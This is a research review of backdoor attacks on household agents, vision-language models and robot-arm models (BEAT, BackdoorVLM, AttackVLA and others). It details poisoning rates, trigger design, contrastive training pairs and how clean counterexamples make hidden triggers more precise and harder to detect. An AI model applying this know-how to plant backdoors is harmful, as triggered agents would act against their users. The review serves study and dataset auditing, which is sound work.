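Zhan and colleagues presented BEAT, an attack on household agents, at ICLR 2026. The trigger was a knife in the OmniGibson simulator and a vase in the ALFRED simulator. The attacker wanted the agent to put the knife on the sofa and drop the vase on the floor. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, the current picture and a record of its actions so far, and writes its next action.

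The researchers first fine-tuned three models in the ordinary way, on a mixture of normal runs and attack runs. The last two columns of the table give the share of normal tasks that each agent completed when no trigger was present.

| Model | Simulator | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | Normal tasks completed | Normal tasks after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniGibson | 47.6% | 7.0% | 10% | 17% |
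| Qwen2-VL-7B | ALFRED | 40.2% | 22.5% | 17% | 32% |
| InternVL3-8B | OmniGibson | 46.5% | 50.0% | 11% | 19% |
| InternVL3-8B | ALFRED | 69.0% | 81.3% | 16% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | OmniGibson | 32.4% | 10.0% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | ALFRED | 55.8% | 19.5% | 14% | 36% |

Each simulator had 100 test scenarios with the trigger and 100 without it. Rates such as 47.6% and 22.5% are impossible with exactly 100 scenarios, so the researchers presumably left out some runs, perhaps those in which the agent never had the object in view.

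InternVL3 in ALFRED had the highest attack success rate but was the least precise agent. It carried out the attack in 69% of triggered scenarios and also began to reason about the vase in 81.3% of runs that had no vase. These false triggers can't all have made the agent fail its task. If they had, it would have needed to complete 16 of the roughly 19 remaining tasks out of every 100, which is implausible because it completed only 24 in 100 after clean fine-tuning. In many runs the agent probably announced a vase, found nothing to pick up and went back to its task.

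Zhan and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how accurately the backdoor activates. Precision is the share of activations that were correct, and recall is the share of triggered scenarios in which the backdoor activated when it should have.

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The three fine-tuned agents in ALFRED had F1 scores of 0.655, 0.663 and 0.667, no better than an agent would get by ignoring the trigger and always attacking. On a test with equal numbers of triggered and trigger-free scenarios, that agent would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. The comparison is approximate, because the score also requires the agent to start the attack at the right step.

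### Other cues that fit the training data

The published experiments suggest two explanations for these failures. Both are interpretations, since Zhan and colleagues did not test either one separately.

One explanation is that the attack examples differed from the normal ones in more than the presence of the trigger object. The researchers recorded normal runs in homes without the object and attack runs in homes with it, and kept only the steps of each attack run after the object came into view. In OmniGibson, where the object was a knife, this produced 71 normal runs in 11 scenes and 156 attack runs in 6 scenes. The supervised data therefore contained no example of the agent working normally in the same home and at the same point in the same task as an attack example, but without the knife.

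Several rules fit such data. The agent could attack when it sees a knife, when it is in one of the six scenes, or when its recent actions resemble those that preceded the knife in training. The scenes would be a weaker cue if some of them also appeared in the normal runs, but the recent actions would still differ.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can cause both kinds of failure. Suppose the log-odds of attacking are −6 without any cue, and training raises them to +6 when the knife and the usual surroundings appear together. If the surroundings' signal is twice as strong as the knife's, they contribute four times as much to the score, for the same reason that a model relies more on a trigger word than on a patch. The surroundings then account for 9.6 of the 12 points gained, and the knife for 2.4.

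| What the agent sees | Log-odds of attacking | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Knife in the usual surroundings | +6.0 | 99.8% |
| Usual surroundings, no knife | +3.6 | 97% |
| Knife in quite different surroundings | −3.6 | 3% |
| Neither | −6.0 | 0.2% |

This agent would do very well on a test that compared triggered training scenes with unrelated clean ones, but it would fail if someone removed the knife from a familiar kitchen.

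*BackdoorVLM* provides some support for this explanation. For the refusal and injection backdoors, it drew the poisoned dialogues from a collection that also supplied part of its clean data, so the two groups looked much alike apart from the trigger. Neither backdoor had any false triggering at the lower poisoning rate, even with plain supervised fine-tuning.

The substitution backdoor was different, because all its poisoned examples concerned cars. After 200 examples with a patch as the trigger, LLaVA-1.5 called cars bananas in 17.1% of triggered tests and 11.2% of trigger-free ones. The original model never did. The fine-tuned model had apparently linked the banana answer to cars more than to the patch, even though the data included clean examples about cars. After 1,000 examples, it had learned to respond to the patch, and the trigger-free rate fell to 0.1%.

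A backdoored model that rarely triggers falsely on ordinary inputs can still respond to many strings other than its planted trigger. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report backdooring a few hundred language models with simple supervised fine-tuning. Most of the models trained to answer harmful requests when triggered did not answer them without a trigger. The researchers then attached other strings to the requests, including 12,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, and found many that also unlocked harmful answers. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list.

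These extra triggers may reflect a general weakening of the models' refusals rather than confusion about the planted word. Hughes and colleagues also found changes unrelated to the trigger. Compared with clean fine-tuning, poisoning changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. They conclude that simple fine-tuning also affects how models respond to inputs without the trigger.

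### Few examples show the switch

The other explanation is that only the first step of an attack teaches the agent to notice the trigger, because only that step requires it to see the knife and abandon its task. By the next step, the history already contains an action directed at the knife, so the agent can continue the plan without recognising the knife as the trigger.

In OmniGibson, the 156 attack runs contain 1,533 steps, with about one switch per run, so switches make up about 10% of the attack steps. If the researchers had used all their normal and attack data, switches would have made up 5% of it. Supervised fine-tuning gives a switch no more weight than a step spent carrying the knife across the room. A model can therefore reduce the loss on most attack steps by learning how to continue an attack, while remaining poor at deciding when to start one.

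GPT-4o seems to fit this explanation. When fine-tuned on equal amounts of normal and attack data, it did not learn the switch, and its attack success rate was zero in both simulators. Zhan and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's safety training. They reached 32.4% and 55.8% only after further fine-tuning on a selection in which switches were much more common. The extra examples of the switch apparently made GPT-4o attack, but it also attacked in 10% and 19.5% of runs without the trigger.

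A shortage of switches can't be the whole cause, because all three models had higher false triggering rates in ALFRED than in OmniGibson, even though switches were common in the ALFRED data. ALFRED's 733 attack runs each had one switch and totaled 1,646 steps, so about 45% of the attack steps were switches. Many were near-repeats, since the runs came from 231 combinations of scene, placement and task, but OmniGibson had only half as many combinations.

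Too few switches in the training data would mainly explain missed attacks, because a model that has rarely seen the switch should attack too seldom. The lack of similar trigger-free examples more easily explains false triggering, such as attacks in homes without a vase. The simulators also differ in other ways, including the boxes that OmniGibson draws around objects, so comparing them can't establish either cause.

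The amount of attack data may also have contributed. In ALFRED, InternVL3's training mixture contained as many attack steps as normal steps, while Qwen2-VL's contained 0.3 attack steps for each normal one. So InternVL3's higher false triggering rate (81.3%, compared with 22.5% for Qwen2-VL) doesn't show that it is inherently more prone to misfire.

### One pair, two opposite preferences

BEAT's second training stage, contrastive trigger learning, addresses both possible causes. It uses trigger-free counterparts of the triggered examples, which are identical except that the trigger is missing and the answer is the normal one.

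Suppose a user asks the agent to clean a room, and a knife comes into view after six actions. The researchers replay the same six actions in the same home without the knife, which gives them two pictures with the same instruction and history. They train the agent to prefer picking up the knife over continuing to clean when the knife is in the picture, and to prefer continuing to clean over the attack when it is not.

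The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers. For a history *h*, a picture *v*, a preferred action *a* and a rejected action *b*, it is

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(a | h, v) / π₀(a | h, v)) − log(π(b | h, v) / π₀(b | h, v))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from the end of the supervised stage. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that scales the preference. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. BEAT adds a term that keeps the absolute probability of the preferred action high, and it mixes in ordinary supervised examples to preserve the agent's performance on its tasks.

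Some algebra shows why cues common to both pictures don't help. Let *c* be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of attacking because of anything the two examples share, such as the room, the instruction and the history. Let *t* be the further change caused by the knife. The total change is c + t with the knife and c without it, so the loss for the whole pair is

L(pair) = log(1 + e^(−β(c + t))) + log(1 + e^(βc))

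At the start of this stage, *c* and *t* are both zero. Raising *c* lowers the first term and raises the second at the same rate, so learning to attack in this room doesn't reduce the loss. Raising *t* lowers the first term and doesn't change the second. For any *t*, the loss is lowest when *c* = −t/2, where it equals 2 · log(1 + e^(−βt/2)). The model can then reduce the loss only by responding more strongly to the knife.

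Unpaired data lacks this balance because, if no clean example shares the room and history of an attack example, raising *c* lowers the loss on the attack example without directly raising the loss on other examples.

### What the second stage improved

Zhan and colleagues applied the full method to the two open models. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support preference training with images, so they used only supervised training on GPT-4o.

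| Model | Simulator | Attack success, supervised only | Attack success, full method | F1, supervised only | F1, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniGibson | 47.6% | 77.9% | 0.713 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ALFRED | 40.2% | 59.2% | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| InternVL3-8B | OmniGibson | 46.5% | 74.1% | 0.562 | 0.951 |
| InternVL3-8B | ALFRED | 69.0% | 80.8% | 0.655 | 0.872 |

False triggering fell to zero in all four cases, but each case had only about 100 trigger-free runs, so a true rate of up to roughly 3% is still plausible. A rate that high could cause many misfires in an agent that runs all day.

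The agents also completed more normal tasks than they had after supervised training on the mixed data. They outperformed agents fine-tuned only on normal runs by one to four tasks in 100. That margin is too small to show that the method improves normal performance, but it suggests that the damage from the first stage had disappeared.

The F1 scores show a remaining weakness. If the agents never activated the backdoor wrongly, their precision was 1 and their recall was F1 / (2 − F1). Recall would then be 86% for Qwen2-VL and 91% for InternVL3 in OmniGibson, but 56% and 77% in ALFRED. Qwen2-VL would therefore have failed to start the attack at the expected step in 44% of ALFRED scenarios with a vase. Its attack success rate was slightly higher than its recall, so some attacks apparently began late and still succeeded, possibly because an agent already holding something must put it down before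 it can pick up the vase.

The second stage helped most when attack data was scarce. The researchers varied the ratio of attack steps to normal steps from 0.1 to 1 for Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson, and the full method raised both attack success and normal performance at every ratio. At the smallest ratio, with around 160 attack steps (equivalent to about 16 average runs), it increased attack success more than fivefold. These agents also generally responded to knives in unexpected rooms, which suggests that the backdoor didn't depend on the usual surroundings.

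Another experiment omitted the supervised stage and went directly to contrastive training, again with Qwen2-VL in OmniGibson.

| Training | Attack success rate | False triggering rate | F1 | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage only | 47.6% | 7.0% | 0.713 | 10% |
| Contrastive stage only, ratio 0.5 | 58.1% | 0% | 0.993 | 4% |
| Contrastive stage only, ratio 1.0 | 67.6% | 0% | 0.985 | 3% |
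| Both stages | 77.9% | 0% | 0.923 | 18% |

The contrastive stage alone produced the most accurate activation, with an implied recall of 97% to 99%, but these agents almost lost the ability to do normal tasks. At the lower ratio, only about six in ten of their activated attacks reached the attacker's goal, compared with about nine in ten after both stages. Noticing the trigger and carrying out the plan therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a low attack success rate could come from a weakness in either.

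### Did the loss or the matched data make the difference?

BEAT's main comparison changes both the loss and the training data. The full method adds a new loss and trigger-free counterparts that the supervised agents never saw. Every triggered example in those pairs also shows a switch, so the second stage gives the model more practice at steps that were rare in the first. Running ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs would separate the effects of the loss and the data, but BEAT does not include that test. Omitting the supervised stage does not separate them, because the pairs and the new loss are still used together.

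The algebra gives a reason to expect much of the benefit from the pairs. Suppose the agent chooses between only two actions. The ordinary supervised loss for a pair is then

L(pair) = log(1 + e^(−(s + t))) + log(1 + e^s)

where *s* is the log-odds of attacking without the knife, and *t* is the amount the knife adds. This has the same form as the preference loss with β = 1. Here too the model gains nothing in the long run from a shared cue that makes both attacks more likely, and it can drive the loss toward zero only by raising *t*.

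Real agents choose among many actions and write them as strings of tokens, so the two losses aren't equivalent in practice. The preference loss compares the two actions directly, and wording they share has much less influence. A supervised loss also rewards the model for predicting the shared wording, which may leave a weaker signal about the choice. The preference loss could therefore still help, especially with few pairs.

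An earlier attack on driving models used matched examples without a preference loss. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, trained models to recommend dangerous manoeuvres when an everyday object was in view. For every road picture with the object added, they also included the original picture, paired with the answer the model had given before the attack. The training objective combined the ordinary losses on the two groups of examples.

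Ni and colleagues report a 92% attack success rate with a red balloon as the trigger, and a false attack rate of 0.3%. They argue that matching makes the link between object and response easier to learn, so an attacker needs fewer triggered examples. Their result shows that a precise object trigger is possible without a preference loss. However, their models answered a single question about each scene, so the attack did not involve the long histories that may have misled the household agents.

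### Counterexamples under ordinary fine-tuning

*BackdoorVLM* tested matched data more directly, while keeping ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor was supposed to activate only when a word and an image patch appeared together, but the models had learned to respond to the word alone. So for each of the 200 poisoned examples, the researchers added two counterexamples with the normal answer, one with only the word and one with only the patch. The word-only example is more useful because it differs from the poisoned example only in lacking the patch.

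The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with two kinds of combined trigger. The plain patch is the movable square of noise from the benchmark's other tests. The optimised patch, from *VL-Trojan*, stays in one corner and makes the vision encoder represent different pictures containing it similarly.

| Behaviour | Plain patch, word only | Plain patch, full trigger | Optimised patch, word only | Optimised patch, full trigger |
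|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 79.1% | 81.7% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Injection | 42.6% | 45.6% | 0.2% | 96.8% |
| Jailbreak | 19.7% | 24.0% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| Substitution | 23.2% | 26.8% | 2.1% | 62.6% |
| Hijack | 45.9% | 49.6% | 26.8% | 77.8% |

With the optimised patch, the counterexamples made the injection backdoor depend on the full trigger, as an attacker would want. The word alone went from working every time to working 0.2% of the time, while the full trigger's success rate fell by only about three percentage points. For the hijack, the full trigger's success rate fell further, from 98.6% to 77.8%.

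With the plain patch, the same approach badly weakened the backdoor without making it precise. The full trigger's success rate fell from 99.9% to 24.0% for the jailbreak and from 99.2% to 45.6% for injection. The patch still changed success rates by less than five percentage points on every behaviour.

The likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5 could barely detect the plain patch, which had also failed as a trigger on its own after 200 examples. A poisoned example and its word-only counterexample would then look nearly identical to the model but have opposite answers. With equal numbers of each, the model minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability of one half. The injection and hijack rates are close to one half, although the other three rates are not. Matched data removes the benefit of every other cue, so a model that can't detect the trigger has little left to learn.

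Qwen2.5-VL provides the strongest evidence that counterexamples can help a model learn a weak trigger. When the plain patch was the only trigger, 200 poisoned examples produced refusals in 5.2% of tests. When the trigger combined a word with the patch and training included counterexamples, the word alone produced refusals in 9.8% of tests, and adding the patch raised this to 93.6%. For the hijack, adding the patch raised the rate from 8.8% to 84.7%. Both experiments used the same number of poisoned examples, so the counterexamples seem to have taught Qwen2.5-VL to use a patch it had otherwise ignored.

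Even on Qwen2.5-VL, the results were uneven. For injection, the full trigger worked 67.1% of the time and the word alone 52.0%. For substitution, success with the full trigger fell from 38.8% to 16.4%. Counterexamples can make a trigger more specific without a special loss function, but the result depends on the model, the patch and the behaviour.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can have a similar effect even if nobody designed it as a counterexample. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026), which uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning throughout, found that some poisoned datasets produce almost no backdoor until they are mixed with clean examples of the same kind.

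Its image experiment used a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poisoned examples were 500 digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. The fine-tuning data also included correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. Some of these had a white patch in a different corner, so the network couldn't fit the data by labelling every image with a white patch as 7.

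The researchers then put the trigger on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, digits they had never poisoned. The network labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled clean digits from 0 to 4, this rose to 60.5%, while the network labelled at most 0.3% of test digits without the trigger as 7. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the improvement depended on which clean digits they added, not on the amount of data.

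Without the clean 0s to 4s, the fine-tuning data didn't show whether the label depended on the patch or on the digits themselves. The clean examples showed that it depended on the patch, because those digits kept their own labels without it. The household agents' training data may have lacked the same information about their kitchens. A test on patched digits from 0 to 4 would have missed the problem, because the trigger almost always worked on those with or without the added data.

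A text experiment produced a larger effect. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those lists, which contained no German words, and it never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 lists that the unaltered model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none that mentioned other names. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

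The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. It predicts the share *L* of the behaviour that the fine-tuned model attributes to the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the number of clean ones. The match *q* measures how similar the clean data are to the poisoned examples, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the task (*a*) and to the trigger (*c*). The researchers assume that *a* is much smaller because the task is a more prominent feature than a name. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

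| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Match | Share attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

In this model, the effect of clean examples depends only on their number multiplied by their match. A thousand closely matched examples have the same effect as 100,000 loosely related ones, which would explain why a small set of exact counterparts can be so effective. The last row shows that clean data can't fully replace poisoned data. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists no matter how much clean data was included.

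The experiments mostly show that a close match is important. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero. In another experiment, the model learned to write in a 19th-century style from obsolete bird names, and the most effective clean data gave modern names for the same species. General instructions had some effect in a third experiment, on models trained with examples of cheating at tasks. Harmful answers rose from 6.7% to 9.7% with general instructions and to 15.7% with closely matched clean data.

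Clean data can also make a backdoor more precise when the poison is already effective. In one test, fine-tuning on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice without a trigger produced a model that gave harmful answers to 19% to 25% of prompts of all kinds. When the researchers added a trigger to those examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions, the rate was 49% to 54% with the trigger and 3% to 5% without it, compared with 4.8% for the original model. Loosely related clean data was enough here, probably because the model learned the harmful behaviour easily and only needed to learn when to produce it.

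This may help explain why Zhong and colleagues found less false triggering when the dataset was larger but the number of poisoned examples was the same, though their results varied too much to confirm it.

Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues used two small language models with text-only input, so they did not test image triggers in a vision-language model. The regression also can't explain why one of those language models learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. In the same experiment, the backdoor did not form under a simpler training algorithm. A developer's choice of training method could therefore matter as much as the clean data.

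### Which attackers can use contrast

Contrastive trigger learning requires an attacker who controls training, because the attacker has to choose the preference loss, keep a frozen copy of the partly trained model and run a second training stage against that copy. Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who does all this and then publishes the finished model as a useful household agent.

An attacker who controls only the data can still supply contrast by adding counterexamples, which look harmless because their answers are correct. The *BackdoorVLM* experiments required only changes to the training data. But the attacker would have to guess whether the victim's model can perceive the trigger, and a wrong guess could weaken the backdoor as badly as the plain patch did on LLaVA-1.5. The developer may also provide the contrast unknowingly by combining the poisoned examples with clean data for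 the same task.

BEAT's supervised results are therefore a better guide than its zero false triggering rates for someone assessing an outside dataset, but they are not an upper limit. A small test run on the suspicious examples alone could be especially misleading. In the German experiment, such a run would have found no backdoor, although the same data produced a backdoor in 72% of tests after mixing.

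## How many demonstrations does a triggered sequence of actions need?

Five poisoned demonstrations among 500 can be enough to make a simulated robot fail its task when the trigger appears. Under ordinary fine-tuning, they are rarely enough to make it complete a different task chosen by the attacker. In one comparison, plain poisoning at that level disrupted 73% to 94% of tasks, but the robot completed the attacker's task only 8% to 17% of the time. When the attacker also designed the trigger and controlled the training, the completion rate rose to 75% to 80%. But each demonstration contains many training examples, so the model trained on far more than five poisoned examples.

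### From demonstrations to training examples

A demonstration is a recording of a robot carrying out one complete task. Fine-tuning splits it into many examples, each pairing the instruction and the robot's view at one moment with the one or more movements that followed.

Most of the studies below use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Its four main groups have ten tasks each and vary the layout (Spatial), the objects (Object), the goal (Goal) or all of these over longer tasks (Long). In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 of the 500 demonstrations for the Spatial group. One of their models, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts eight movements at a time, so each training example contains a chunk of eight.

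Suppose each demonstration lasts 120 steps (the tests allowed up to 220), with one camera frame and one movement per step. If a chunk can start at any step with at least seven more after it, each demonstration yields 113 overlapping examples.

| Unit | Poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 5 | 500 |
| Steps | 600 | 60,000 |
| Overlapping chunks | 565 | 56,500 |
| Examples drawn during training | about 4,000 | 400,000 |

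The last row uses the same amount of training as Huang and colleagues' simpler comparison attacks. At that length, the model would see each poisoned chunk about seven times. The poisoned share is 1% in every row because the attacker changes whole demonstrations. It would differ if the poisoned demonstrations were unusually long or short.

The 565 chunks are still worth much less than 565 separate poisoned pictures. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, and all the chunks come from five recordings, with five arrangements of objects and five arm paths. The number of chunks better indicates how much practice the model gets, but the variety it sees depends more on the number of demonstrations.

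### Did plain data poisoning really fail?

*BadVLA* argued in May 2025 that conventional poisoning does not work on vision-language-action models because tasks can last hundreds of steps, the models process vision, language and action together, and good poisoned demonstrations are hard to make. In its experiments on LIBERO, two simpler attacks had a success rate of zero, while its two-stage training method reached 96% to 98%.

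The zero success rates are weak evidence about poisoning. In the plain attack, *BadVLA* paired pictures containing the trigger with random movements. The resulting models completed no tasks, with or without the trigger, whereas the original models completed at least 95%. The study multiplies the attack's success rate by the share of normal performance the model keeps, so a model that can't complete tasks without the trigger scores zero even if it also fails whenever the trigger appears.

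A modest amount of poisoned data should not have had this effect. As long as clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, a model gets the lowest loss by moving normally without the trigger and randomly with it. The collapse suggests the poisoned share was very high or the training went wrong in some other way, but the study gives no poisoning rate. The other simple attack, which used a different loss to push triggered movements toward extreme values, also left models unable to do anything.

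BadVLA's own method was effective, but it has no poison count to compare with those in other studies, because neither of its two training stages shows the model what to do when the trigger appears. The robot fails because the rest of the model never learned to handle the features that the trigger produces.

The next table shows averages over the four LIBERO groups.

| Trigger | Tasks completed without trigger | Tasks completed with trigger | Attack success rate |
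|---|---|---|---|
| Block of pixels | 95.9% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Red mug | 96.7% | 1.3% | 97.8% |
| Red stick | 95.0% | 1.3% | 96.1% |

The attack also worked on SpatialVLA, a different model, in another simulator. The model's success on three tasks fell from 70% without the trigger to zero with it. The arm typically started in the right direction and then drifted away from the object, which was enough because the attack aims only to make the task fail. BadVLA left attacks that produce a chosen outcome to future work.

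### Teaching a chosen sequence

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether poisoned demonstrations could teach a model a particular sequence of movements. The trigger combined an object in the scene, such as a popcorn container, with a phrase in the instruction. For each task, the researchers picked the attacker's sequence at random from the same LIBERO group. They fine-tuned three models on clean and poisoned demonstrations, using the ordinary loss and a poisoning rate of 4%.

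| Model | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100% | 90.0% | 92.2% | 19.2% | 75.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 87.8% | 53.3% | 44.4% | 21.0% | 51.6% |
| π0-fast | 56.7% | 82.2% | 10.0% | 44.0% | 48.2% |

The researchers counted a test as a success only if the robot reproduced the attacker's sequence. Plain poisoning can therefore produce long, targeted behaviour, at least in simulation, though not reliably for every model and task. Li, Zhao and colleagues say results on the Long group were poor because a few poisoned demonstrations could not cover its varied tasks.

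They also tested three poisoning rates. If they used 500 demonstrations per group, as Huang and colleagues did, those rates correspond to about 10, 20 and 50 poisoned demonstrations.

| Model | 2% poisoned | 4% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 61.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.1% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| π0-fast | 28.1% | 43.2% | 41.4% |

More poisoned data usually raised the success rate on average, but individual results were erratic. For π0-fast on the Spatial group, success rose from 44.4% to 82.2% and then fell to 41.1%, while on OpenVLA's Long tasks it rose steadily from 7.8% to 49.4%. The study also gives two different averages for π0-fast at 4% poison, 48.2% and 43.2%, so small differences in success mean little.

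The phrase was a better trigger than the object. Averaged over the three models, backdoors with only the phrase succeeded 66.7% of the time, those with only the object 46.2%, and those with both 58.4%. The gap was largest for OpenVLA on the Goal group, where the phrase worked every time and the object worked 5.3% of the time. This matches the advantage of words over patches in vision-language models. The combined results are therefore a poor guide to how well the attack would work for someone who can place an object in a room but can't change what the user types.

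### Five demonstrations among 500

Huang and colleagues set a harder test, with a poisoning rate of only 1% and no change to the instruction. The trigger was an extra object, usually a cup, and the robot had to pick it up and put it on a plate or in another set place instead of doing what the user asked. A trial counted as a success only if the robot approached, grasped, lifted and released the object, and the object then stayed in the right place for 12 consecutive steps. The researchers ran 500 trials with the trigger for each model and task group.

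For comparison, Huang and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks to the same demonstrations. *AttackVLA* uses a combined trigger, while *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses only an object. Both mix clean and poisoned demonstrations in ordinary fine-tuning. The table compares the object-only attack with Huang and colleagues' own method, averaged over the four groups. "Disrupted" means that the robot did not complete the user's task.

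| Model | Plain poisoning, disrupted | Plain poisoning, target completed | Full method, disrupted | Full method, target completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94.2% | 7.7% | 98.8% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 79.5% | 17.2% | 94.7% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 73.9% | 13.9% | 89.1% | 80.3% |

Poisoning did not cause all of the disruption, since unpoisoned OpenVLA failed 32.3% of tasks when the trigger object was present, and the other three models failed 6% to 9%. But five demonstrations were clearly enough to implant a backdoor through ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks that only need the robot to fail therefore don't require a changed training objective, contrary to BadVLA's claim.

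In the full method, the attacker uses the model's parameters to adjust the trigger object's appearance, size and position, then trains separate sets of added parameters on the clean and poisoned demonstrations and merges them into one model. These results therefore apply to an attacker who controls training, not to one who can only add data.

The backdoor also worked on tasks that had no poisoned demonstrations. In the Spatial experiment with OpenVLA-OFT, the five poisoned demonstrations came from five of the ten tasks, but the researchers tested all ten. The robot completed the target in 432 of 500 tests. At most 250 of those successes could have come from the five tasks with poisoned demonstrations, so at least 182 came from the 250 tests on the other five (73%).

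### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the target behaviour explain most of the apparent conflict. The same five demonstrations and ordinary training made OpenVLA fail 94.2% of the time but complete the attacker's task only 7.7% of the time. One serious mistake is enough to cause failure, while completing the task requires every stage to go right. A robot with a 95% chance of completing each of five stages would finish all five 77% of the time, but with a 70% chance per stage it would finish only 17% of the time.

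Huang and colleagues found that the robot nearly always reacted to the trigger, and that after plain poisoning, OpenVLA-OFT almost always approached the object. With the object-only attack, about half of all tests then failed between lifting the object and releasing it. With the combined trigger, 45% failed between release and stable placement. Like the household agents in BEAT, these robots responded to the trigger more reliably than they completed the planned actions. Five demonstrations seem to be enough to teach a robot where to go, but too few to teach it to recover when its grip or position differs from the recordings.

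The trigger's design accounted for much of the improvement from the full method. In the Spatial experiment, the model trained with the method's changes completed the target 20.4% of the time with the original object and 86.4% with the optimised one. With the optimised object but one shared set of added parameters, the rate was 68.8%. A well-chosen object can therefore partly replace extra demonstrations, although choosing it this way requires access to the model. On an easier test with more poison, the object's form made little difference. When Li, Zhao and colleagues used a cup, a wine bottle or a popcorn container as the only trigger for OpenVLA, each worked at least 98.9% of the time on the Object group.

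The training method mattered partly because clean and poisoned demonstrations interfered with each other. Huang and colleagues found that their updates opposed each other in 68% of measured cases with shared parameters, compared with 38% under the full method. This weakens the argument that only the number of poisoned examples matters, which assumes that clean data does little to undo their effect. Clean robot demonstrations show similar scenes and identical instructions but different movements, so they may undo more of that effect than unrelated text does. None of these studies tested this directly by adding clean demonstrations while holding the number of poisoned ones fixed.

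On OpenVLA-OFT, the full method also had an advantage over plain poisoning because it started from a model already fine-tuned on clean demonstrations. The plain attacks started from a less specialised model that still had to learn the tasks. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because the full method still reached only 20.4% with the original object.

The content of the poisoned demonstrations probably matters too. BadVLA's plain attack used random movements, which don't lead to any goal. Huang and colleagues recorded complete runs in the simulator, kept only the successful ones and replayed them to check that they worked. This difference may explain their better results, but nobody compared good and bad demonstrations with everything else kept the same.

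The combined trigger completed the target sequence on OpenVLA 61.1% of the time in *AttackVLA*, with 2% poison, but only 10.6% of the time when Huang and colleagues tested it with 1%. Doubling the poison seems unlikely to account for the whole difference. The source of the target movements may help explain it. *AttackVLA* took its target sequences from LIBERO itself, so the clean demonstrations may have taught the model the same movements, leaving the backdoor only to select them. *AttackVLA* also poisoned demonstrations from every task, while Huang and colleagues' Spatial set covered only half the tasks. The two studies' success criteria differ as well, so the cause remains uncertain.

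### Does it matter how the model produces actions?

OpenVLA writes each movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes words. OpenVLA-OFT predicts a chunk of continuous movements at once. π0 and π0.5 use flow matching, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a sequence of movements. An, Luo and colleagues argue in *FlowHijack* that attacks designed for models that write movements as tokens can't be applied directly to flow-matching models.

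Poisoned demonstrations don't depend on tokens, though attacks that manipulate the tokens themselves may. The attacker supplies pictures and movements, and each model learns from them with its usual loss. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, plain poisoning achieved the attacker's target about as often on the two flow-matching models as on OpenVLA-OFT.

Grouping actions into chunks could make a sequence easier to hijack because the model has fewer predictions to get right. A 220-step task requires 220 predictions from a model that chooses one movement at a time, but only 28 from one that carries out eight movements before using a new camera image. Xu, Shang and colleagues also point out in *SilentDrift* that the robot doesn't use new images to correct itself within a chunk, so small deviations at each step can add up.

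Neither design had consistently higher completion rates. OpenVLA had the lowest rate of Huang and colleagues' four models but the highest of the three in *AttackVLA*. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it was also the weakest at normal tasks, completing 76.5% after clean fine-tuning compared with 94% to 97% for the others, and a robot that often drops objects will also drop them while carrying out the attacker's sequence.

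### Physical robots

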